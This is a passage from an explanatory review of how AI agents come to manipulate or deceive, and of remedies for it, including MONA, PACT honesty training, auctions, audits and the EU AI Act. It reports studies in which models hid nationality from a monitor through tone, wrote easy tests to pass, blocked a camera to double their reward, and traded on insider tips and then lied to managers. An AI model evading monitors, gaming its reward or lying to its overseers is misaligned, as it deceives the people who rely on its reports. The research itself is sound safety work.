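|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Deceives | Deceives |
| Path-specific objective | Best honest policy | Learns nothing |
| Shielding | Best honest policy | Best honest policy |

The signaller in the number game can earn reward only by informing the target. Once the objective excludes the signaller's influence on the bet, every message scores the same. The signaller then has no reason to prefer a true message to a random one, and the target learns nothing about X.

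The same thing would happen to a tutoring program if its designers marked students' beliefs as delicate, because every lesson would earn the same reward. Maria's scheduling assistant, trained to ignore its effect on Omar's assistant, would still name whichever slot it expected Omar's to name, but it would gain nothing by mentioning that Maria collects her daughter at three. Marking fewer beliefs as delicate doesn't solve this, because a lie and a truthful warning can change the same belief.

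Shielding avoids this drawback by relying on the deception check, so it has the same limits as that check, such as failing to detect threats. The method also needs a safe policy to start from, and Sahbane and colleagues do not know whether it reliably leads to a good one. Both of their games last one round, have a target whose policy never changes, and can be solved by hand. The comparison clearly shows what is lost by blocking all influence, but it provides little evidence of how a shield would perform on a large model.

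### Shorter horizons

A simpler idea is to make the agent count only its next few rewards. It then cannot learn a plan that takes longer than that. It also has less reason to accept less reward now to make a person more agreeable later, as in the conspiracy example.

Carroll and colleagues point out that a short horizon can also hide the downsides of influence. Suppose a recommender gets a reward of 3 for showing clickbait to a user who trusts it and 2 for showing ordinary news, but after any clickbait the user is disillusioned and everything earns 1. With a horizon of one step, the recommender chooses clickbait. Over three steps, starting with clickbait earns 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, while showing only news earns 6. The best plan is to show news twice and then clickbait, for 7, because the user's disillusionment then reduces only rewards beyond the horizon.

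YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. However, a longer horizon could let a recommender learn how to make its users addicted. Whether real recommenders have learned this is still an open question.

No simple rule connects the length of the horizon to the incentive. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which influencing someone earns a reward of 1 at every step, while leaving them alone earns almost nothing at first and then 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on. Influence is the better choice only when the horizon is an odd number of steps. Real cases are unlikely to alternate like this, but a designer who shortens the horizon to remove one kind of influence may still introduce another.

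Nor does even the shortest horizon remove every incentive, since the booking assistant could earn a thumbs-up with a single lie.

### Eight ways to score a person who changes

Carroll and colleagues also ask whether a better choice of evaluator would solve the problem. They compare eight objectives for an agent whose actions can change what a person wants:

| Objective | Who scores the agent's actions | Main weakness |
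|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each step | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to being changed |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the agent | Can't credit the agent for helping them improve on that, and may still push them elsewhere |
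| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but only policies that leave their natural development unchanged are allowed | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The current person, for the next step only | Allows quick influence and limits what the agent can do |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen by the designers | Someone has to choose the right version |
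| ParetoUD | Every version, each of which must do at least as well as without the agent | One version can veto almost anything |

The last objective is named after "unambiguous desirability". Among the policies that pass its test, it selects one that cannot be improved for any version of the person without making another version worse off.

Final reward and ParetoUD fail in opposite ways on the example of Diana and her AI trainer. Final reward counts only the preferences of the energised Diana that the trainer produces, so the trainer nudges her constantly, whatever she says while she is tired. Bob's example has the same numbers, so final reward also favours turning him into a conspiracy theorist.

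Under ParetoUD, the trainer leaves Bob alone, but it can never nudge Diana either. A single nudge while she is tired replaces a 10 with a −100, which cuts tired Diana's total over ten steps from 100 to −10. Her tired self would be worse off than without the trainer, so ParetoUD rules out the nudge. This makes the trainer much less useful, because it can never encourage a tired person to exercise.

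Carroll and colleagues place path-specific objectives close to the natural shifts objective, which fails in the case of Derek, the would-be poet. His ambition would never change without an assistant, so under this objective the assistant pushes him into poetry, just as it would if scored by his initial preferences. An objective can therefore keep the assistant from using Derek's preferences as a means and still let it harm him by satisfying them.

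Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no objective that is right in every case. Designers will have to choose between being so cautious that the system often does nothing and judging which influence is acceptable. The paper is cautiously optimistic about the second option, because people help one another in acceptable ways without having settled the theory. However, the comparison assumes that designers know how each version of the person would score every action. Real designers would have to estimate these scores, which would make the choice harder.

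### Replacing foresight with approval

An agent with a one-step horizon cannot learn from experience that an action will be useful later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose that an overseer supply this foresight. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the agent maximises

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is the overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later on. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can therefore learn a long plan, but only if each step makes sense to the overseer.

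They use the path test to prove that this removes the agent's control incentive over all later states and rewards. The agent still has an incentive to control the approval for its current action, for instance by misleading the person who gives it.

The MONA paper compared its method with ordinary reinforcement learning on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, using the same rewards for both. In one task, the model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, the applicant's nationality predicted the right decision every time, while their cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

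The ordinary model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet the monitor penalised almost nothing. The model had learned to hint at nationality through its tone. For a Welsh applicant, whom it should accept, it called the ratio of income to expenses favourable. When the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English" and kept every other fact the same, it warned that the applicant had very little to spare. Swapping nationalities this way greatly reduced the ordinary model's score but did not affect the MONA model's, which was about the best possible without using nationality.

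In a second task, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The ordinary model learned to write correct but very easy tests. It earned more reward than the MONA model, but its code did worse on a separate set of good tests.

Another version of the loan task showed that approval has to come from a prediction, because basing it on results brought back an incentive to influence another decision-maker. In this version, a separate, fixed model made the loan decision, and the approval for each summary depended on how that decision turned out. The summarising model still had a one-step horizon, but it learned to choose a tone that led the other model to use nationality, even though that model wasn't told the nationality.

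MONA also does not prevent manipulation that is rewarded within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues say this about flattery, and it applies to the booking assistant's lie too. MONA could help more with an assistant that changes what users do early in a conversation to get better ratings later, if whoever approves the early advice can recognise the danger.

The researchers tried one task with two competing agents, but the results were inconclusive. The agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each was guaranteed to value the item more than the other did in half of them. Both could have gained by taking turns to win at very low prices. The researchers expected ordinary training to produce this arrangement and MONA to prevent it. During ordinary training, the agents explored ways to coordinate, such as using an opening bid of 0.0001 or 0.01 to signal how much they were willing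 to pay. But they always went back to competing, so there was no collusion for MONA to prevent.

The most precise figures come from a simpler setting with no language model. On a small grid, an agent should push one box into a hole, but it can block a camera and collect a reward for two. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, confirmed the original contrast from the published results, then replaced the exact approval signal with one learned from examples:

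| Training | Blocked the camera to collect twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

The 0% in the last row offers limited reassurance because that agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and usually failed at the task. It may not have trained long enough to learn to cheat. Heath also attributes the low success rate to too little optimisation.

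MONA also rules out good plans that the overseer would not understand. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it on the systems of the time, whose mistakes they thought developers could still detect and correct. They intended it for later systems whose plans people can't reliably judge.

### Training a team to be honest

Another approach leaves the incentive in place and trains the agent to be honest despite it. *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated insider trading. An agent managing a firm's investments receives a secret tip about a merger, along with public advice to hold. It decides whether to trade, reports its reasons to a manager and then answers a direct question about what it knew. No prompt tells it to use or hide the tip.

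Single agents and teams of three did the same task. In each team, one member gathered information, one proposed a strategy, and one made the decision and wrote the report. Across seven open models, single agents traded on the tip in 35% of runs and teams in 68%. Single agents lied in their report and kept lying when questioned in 31% of all runs, and teams did so in 62%.

The remedy, called PACT, has two stages. The researchers first fine-tune both a small "teacher" model and a "student", which is often larger, on general examples of honesty. These include disclosing harmful instructions and admitting to earlier lies, but nothing about insider trading. The student then writes its own replies to further prompts. At each word (strictly, each token), training moves the student's probabilities, p, towards the teacher's, q, by reducing

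Σ p × log(p/q),

where the sum runs over every possible next word. Suppose the student would continue with an excuse 60% of the time and an admission 40% of the time, while the teacher's figures are 10% and 90%. The sum is then about 0.75, and it falls to 0 when the two agree. Because the student writes the replies, it gets corrected in the situations that its own habits lead to.

These are the shares of all runs in which the agents kept lying under questioning:

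| | Original models | After honesty examples | After PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agents | 31% | 16% | 6% |
| Teams | 62% | 30% | 15% |
| Teams under "existential pressure" | 87% | 51% | 28% |

Under existential pressure, the condition with the strongest threat, PACT reduced the rate from 80% to 3% when the prompt also told teams to act ethically. The loss in ability was small, with scores on three standard tests falling by at most 3.2 percentage points.

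Much of the improvement from the honesty examples came from agents trading on the tip less often. Teams' rate of insider trading fell from 68% to 37%. Among teams that traded, the share that lied and kept lying fell only from about 91% to 81%.

PACT did not always improve on the examples alone. For sequential teams of Llama-3.1-8B agents facing a high risk of detection, insider trades rose from 15% after the honesty examples to 20% after PACT, and persistent lying rose from 12% to 14%. Each figure comes from 400 runs, so differences this small could be due to chance. Another language model judged all the replies, and Onyame and colleagues note that it may have misclassified some.

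PACT does not change the payoffs in the simulation, so an agent still has as much to gain by lying to the manager. If a company later trained such agents for profit, the new reward could work against the honesty training, much as training on ratings overcame earlier safety training in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. Onyame and colleagues tested their models after PACT without further training for reward.

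## Can the rules of an interaction make manipulation unprofitable?

Only the people who train an agent can change its training objective. Omar cannot retrain Maria's assistant, and neither can the marketplace or auction site where their two assistants meet. But whoever runs such a site sets its rules, and may be able to choose rules under which agents gain nothing by lying. Economists call this mechanism design. A rule is strategy-proof if no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

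### An auction that rewards honest bids

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose Maria's assistant submits a sealed bid for an hour of computing time that is worth 10 to her. Her gain is 10 minus the price if she wins and 0 if she doesn't:

| Highest rival bid | Honest bid of 10 | Overbid of 13 | Underbid of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
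| 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Her bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays if she does. Bidding 13 instead of 10 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between 10 and 13, and then she pays more than the hour is worth to her. Bidding 7 changes it only if that rival bid is between 7 and 10, and then she loses an hour she could have bought for less than it is worth to her. The honest bid of 10 is never worse than any other, so her assistant gains nothing by guessing what its rivals will do.

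This guarantee covers only what bidders tell the auctioneer. If Omar's assistant is the only rival and plans to bid 8, Maria gains 2. If her assistant first convinces Omar's that the machines are faulty and the hour is worth only 3, she gains 7. A strategy-proof rule can therefore leave participants with a reason to manipulate one another.

### Where strategy-proof rules run out

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, covers rules that pick one of three or more options from people's rankings, without using chance or payments. If every option can win and people may rank them in any order, then either one person always decides the result or someone can sometimes gain by lying about their ranking.

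Suppose nine assistants vote on whether to hold a meeting in the morning, at noon or in the afternoon, and the slot with the most votes wins. Four prefer the morning, three prefer the afternoon, and two prefer noon but would rather have the afternoon than the morning. If all vote honestly, the morning wins with four votes. If the two noon supporters vote for the afternoon instead, the afternoon wins with five, and they are better off.

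Strategy-proof rules exist when preferences are more limited. Suppose three people want to spend 20%, 60% and 70% of a budget on training, and each prefers a result closer to their own figure. Taking the average would reward exaggeration, as it did when an AI averaged people's demonstrations. If the rule takes the middle figure instead, the result is 60%, and the third person can't raise it by reporting 100%. The first person could change the result only by reporting more than 60%, which would move it further from the 20% they want.

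Payments can also make manipulation unprofitable, because they make exaggeration expensive. Suppose a morning meeting is worth €5 more to Maria than an afternoon one, while the afternoon is worth €3 more to Omar. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule picks the slot with the higher total value and charges each person whatever their report costs the others. Here the meeting is in the morning, and Maria pays €3. If Omar's assistant claims that the afternoon is worth €6 more to him, he gets it but pays €5 for something worth €3 to him. The second-price auction works the same way, since the winner pays what the hour was worth to the next bidder.

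### Rules that learn from past behaviour

A rule that is strategy-proof in one round can lose that property over repeated rounds if the rule-maker learns from the results. Suppose Maria's assistant is the only bidder in ten weekly auctions, and pays the minimum price whenever it wins. The minimum starts at 4, and each week the site resets it to 80% of the assistant's last bid. If the assistant always bids Maria's true value of 10, she gains 6 in the first week, but the minimum then rises to 8 and she gains only 2 in each of the other nine, for a total of 24. If it always bids 5, the minimum stays at 4 and she gains 60 in total.

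Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, propose that the rule-maker react more slowly. Suppose an agent's payoff each round is between 0 and 1, and it values each round at γ times the one before. If its behaviour affects the rules only after D rounds, the most it can gain later by misleading the rule-maker now is

γ^D + γ^(D+1) + … = γ^D / (1 − γ).

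With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a delay of 50 rounds, the agent won't give up more than about 0.05 in any round to mislead the rule-maker. For a more patient agent, with γ at 0.99, the same protection requires a delay of nearly 760 rounds. Waiting also slows the rule-maker's learning. *Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) uses a similar delay against agents that can also misreport their type and take hidden actions.

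Two analyses from 2026 ask how much an agent can achieve by misrepresenting itself to a system that is learning which incentives to offer. In *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies*, Araldo, Mayer and colleagues (2026) study a regulator that offers people personalised subsidies for greener choices. (VCG payments don't suit this problem, because the regulator wants to reduce harms such as emissions, not maximise the participants' total value.) In their simulation of London travel, the regulator offers keen cyclists nothing and people who prefer to drive £0.90 for cycling. A cyclist can pose as a driver to get the subsidy, but the regulator infers people's profiles from their past choices, so the cyclist has to keep driving to look like a driver. They prove that the gain from posing in round t is at most

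R × √((t − 1) × K / 2),

where R is the difference in the person's average utility between the largest and smallest subsidies. K measures how strongly a single choice can distinguish the two profiles. If the profiles are hard to tell apart, a false one takes longer to establish, so a less accurate regulator can be harder to exploit.

Posing also costs the cyclist at least some amount C per round in unwanted driving. It therefore cannot pay in any round where

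t < 1 + (2/K) × (C/R)².

If K is 0.1 and C is half of R, this rules out a gain in the first five rounds. In the London simulation, people lost more by posing than they gained, so honesty was the better strategy. Lying was profitable when the regulator believed whatever profile people declared.

These results assume that the person picks one false profile and then makes somewhat random choices that fit it. Araldo and colleagues exclude more elaborate planning because people rarely do it. But an AI agent might plan, for example by driving only when doing so is most likely to change the regulator's estimate, and the bound would not cover such planning.

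Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, bound the rule-maker's loss instead of the agent's gain. The rule-maker, or leader, sets incentives based on its estimate of a private number that describes the agent, or follower. The leader sees the follower's actions with some noise, and the follower can distort them at some loss to itself. Suppose the follower's total squared distortion over T rounds is at most a constant times B. Under the best learning rule, the leader's worst-case total loss then grows in proportion to the larger of log T and min(B, T).

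Over 10,000 rounds, log T is only about 9, so a leader with an honest follower loses almost nothing per round. If B grows in proportion to T, the leader keeps losing a roughly constant amount per round, however long it learns. But a little distortion can help a leader with a poor learning rule. In one example, the leader's estimate averaged only 46% of the true number. The follower wanted the estimate to be three times the true number, so a small distortion reduced the error and the leader's loss. A larger distortion made the leader worse off than if the follower had been honest.

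### Making lies expensive

Where honesty is not already the best policy, the rule-maker can check some claims and punish false ones. This gives the target some of the protection it would have if it could observe the facts itself. A lie stops paying when

chance of detection × loss if caught > gain from the lie.

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) gives the example of someone who narrowly fails to qualify for a loan. The applicant can earn a credential, which costs 0.6, or fake a statement of assets, which costs 0.2. Faking saves 0.4, but an applicant who is caught loses 2, because they forfeit the loan, worth 1, and incur a penalty of 1. Faking therefore has the lower expected cost only when the chance of detection is below 0.4/2, or 20%. At 5%, the expected cost of faking is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the applicant fakes the statement. At 40%, it is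 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential.

A 20% chance of losing 2 deters this applicant as much as a 2% chance of losing 20, but the choice between them matters to honest people whom the lender wrongly accuses. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers rare checks and severe penalties, while frequent checks and mild penalties are better for society. Checks beyond those needed to deter lying only add false accusations.

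Exclusion can replace a fine as the penalty. The scheme in *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) audits participants and excludes those that exaggerate, but never truthful ones. When many agents might lie, the auditor also has to plan for how they respond together. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) shows how to compute the best audit policy efficiently, even if the agents settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the auditor.

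### Do penalties work on language models?

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play ten buyers and ten sellers for ten rounds. A good item cost $4 to make and sold for $8, while a poor one cost $2 and sold for $3. Selling a poor item as good therefore earned $6, compared with $4 for selling a good one. One version of the market let buyers rate sellers. A second version also let sellers back a claim with an $8 deposit, which they lost if a buyer successfully challenged it.

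If buyers challenge a share p of false claims, lying with a deposit earns 6 − 8p per item, which is less than the 4 that honesty earns if p is above 25%. But each seller had $18 to spend per round, enough for nine poor items or four good ones. If the deposit doesn't come out of that budget, lying earns 9 × (6 − 8p) per round and honesty earns 16, so p has to exceed about 53% for honesty to earn more.

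The average results per run were:

| | Ratings only | Ratings and deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of poor items as good | 46 | 14 |
| All sales | 357 | 462 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

The experiment was not a fair test of reputation because buyers had enough money to buy everything on sale, so a bad rating never reduced a seller's profit. Sellers could also skip the deposit, lie and still make sales. A seller that cared only about profit would have lied about every item in both markets. GPT-4o lied much less than that even without deposits, and the payoffs alone don't explain why deposits made it more honest. When the researchers added messages about a price war, deposits made little difference to the number of false sales.

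In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four language models write product listings for simulated shops, where a lower rating meant fewer sales. The platform could not check the listings and saw only complaints, some of them mistaken, so it lowered a seller's rating only if complaints exceeded the level an honest seller would receive. The penalty was harsher for highly rated sellers, because their buyers were less likely to question a false claim. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a flat penalty.

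The penalty alone barely changed what the models wrote. They became more honest only when, after their rating had fallen, their prompt also included a note to watch their rating and sales and reconsider whatever might have lowered them. The note didn't mention honesty. When it stayed in the prompt from then on, fabrication fell by 57 percentage points in Gemma and 62 in Llama, the two open models, and by 17 in a version of GPT and 34 in a version of Gemini. A generic note added at the same points had no effect, and explaining in every prompt that lying would reduce sales left the fabrication rate near 50%.

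The standard theory assumes that a seller will work out why it is losing sales, but these models mostly failed to do so. A marketplace usually can't edit its sellers' prompts, so it would have to rely on the sellers' owners to add such a note. The owners would have a reason to add it if lying reduced their sales.

Buyers also have to act on what they learn about sellers. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had GPT-5.1 play both experts and customers, and the customers could not tell which treatment they needed. Over 16 rounds, experts instructed to maximise their own payoff almost always planned to give customers with a serious problem the cheap treatment, which would not solve it. Customers chose mainly on price and kept returning to experts who had cheated them. Together they earned $55 per market when they could recognise experts from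 earlier rounds and $160 when they could not. They would have earned $102 if they had all stayed away. When experts had no stated goal, recognition instead raised customers' earnings from $103 to $184.

In a one-round version, a liability rule required experts to solve the customer's problem, so they could no longer undertreat. Experts without instructions to care about customers still overcharged.

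### Cheap identities and copies

A penalty works only if the liar has something to lose. An agent with a bad record may be able to abandon its account and open another, which *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) calls whitewashing. Market participants can distrust newcomers until they build up a record, but this also penalises honest newcomers.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) treats a reputation as an asset that an agent can cash in. Cheating pays if the immediate gain exceeds the value of the lost reputation plus the cost of starting again. Suppose an established account earns €100 a week, while a new one earns €40 a week for its first ten weeks. Abandoning the old account costs €600, so a one-off fraud worth €500 doesn't pay. If fake reviews cut the rebuilding period to two weeks, the cost falls to €120 and the fraud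 pays. A good reputation can also make cheating more tempting, because customers entrust more money to the agent.

A deposit of €400 would make the fraud unprofitable again if the marketplace were certain to catch it. With a 50% chance of detection, the deposit would have to be much larger. Gatta and colleagues note that deposits also make honest business more expensive.

Fake reviews can be very cheap. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for blockchain registries where AI agents can register identities and rate one another. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that the standard's registries have been running on Ethereum since January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that a single feedback record, costing between $0.0027 and $0.055 depending on the blockchain, was enough to fabricate a reputation. It also found that one reviewer had left 1,181 records for the same agent.

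Using many identities, known as a Sybil attack, can also defeat payment rules that are safe when each person has one account. In the VCG example, suppose Omar's assistant opens two accounts and claims through each that the afternoon is worth €6. Either claim alone outweighs Maria's €5, so removing one account would not change the result. Neither account has to pay, so Omar gets the afternoon for free.

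One response is to make false reputations expensive or less useful. *Anduin* (2026) bases ratings on settled payments, so creating a false record costs money. *AgentValve* limits how much trust honest agents extend to any part of a network, and fake accounts can't raise that limit by vouching for one another.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tying every agent to an accountable person or organisation, so that others can see when several agents have the same owner. This could also make penalties effective against copies. Suppose a company runs 100 copies of an agent, each lie earns €10, and each lie has a 10% chance of detection. If the company loses only the account that lied, worth €20, the expected loss is €2 and lying is profitable. If the company loses all 100 accounts when one lie is detected, the loss is €2,000, and the expected loss from a single lie is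 €200. Even if every copy lies once, the company gains at most €1,000 and is almost certain to lose the €2,000.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act (2024) holds companies responsible for manipulation by the systems they sell or use. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, bans an AI practice if all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
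- Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- They lead someone to make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or to others.

A separate ban, in Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a significantly harmful way. Fines for breaking either ban can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. (For small companies, the lower figure is the limit.)

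A regulator does not have to show that the company intended the harm. In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission recognises that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback that rewards them. Ordinary advertising and otherwise lawful persuasion remain legal. As with other definitions of manipulation, the hardest part to prove may be what the person would have done without the system's influence.

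The booking assistant's lie is deceptive and could stop a user from buying a ticket elsewhere, but a missed weekend trip may not count as significant harm. If an assistant persuaded a transplant patient to skip their medication, significant harm would be much easier to show.

For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €700 million. If manipulation earned the company €20 million, a 3% chance of the full fine would make manipulation unprofitable. The chance would have to be higher if regulators usually imposed smaller fines.

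The ban in Article 5(1)(a) protects only people. If Maria's assistant deceives Omar's into accepting a bad contract, it has distorted the behaviour of a program, which does not by itself break the ban. The ban could apply if Omar's assistant passed the false claim on to him and he relied on it, provided the other conditions were met. If his assistant signs without consulting him, he suffers the same loss but would probably have to rely on other law, such as contract or fraud law.
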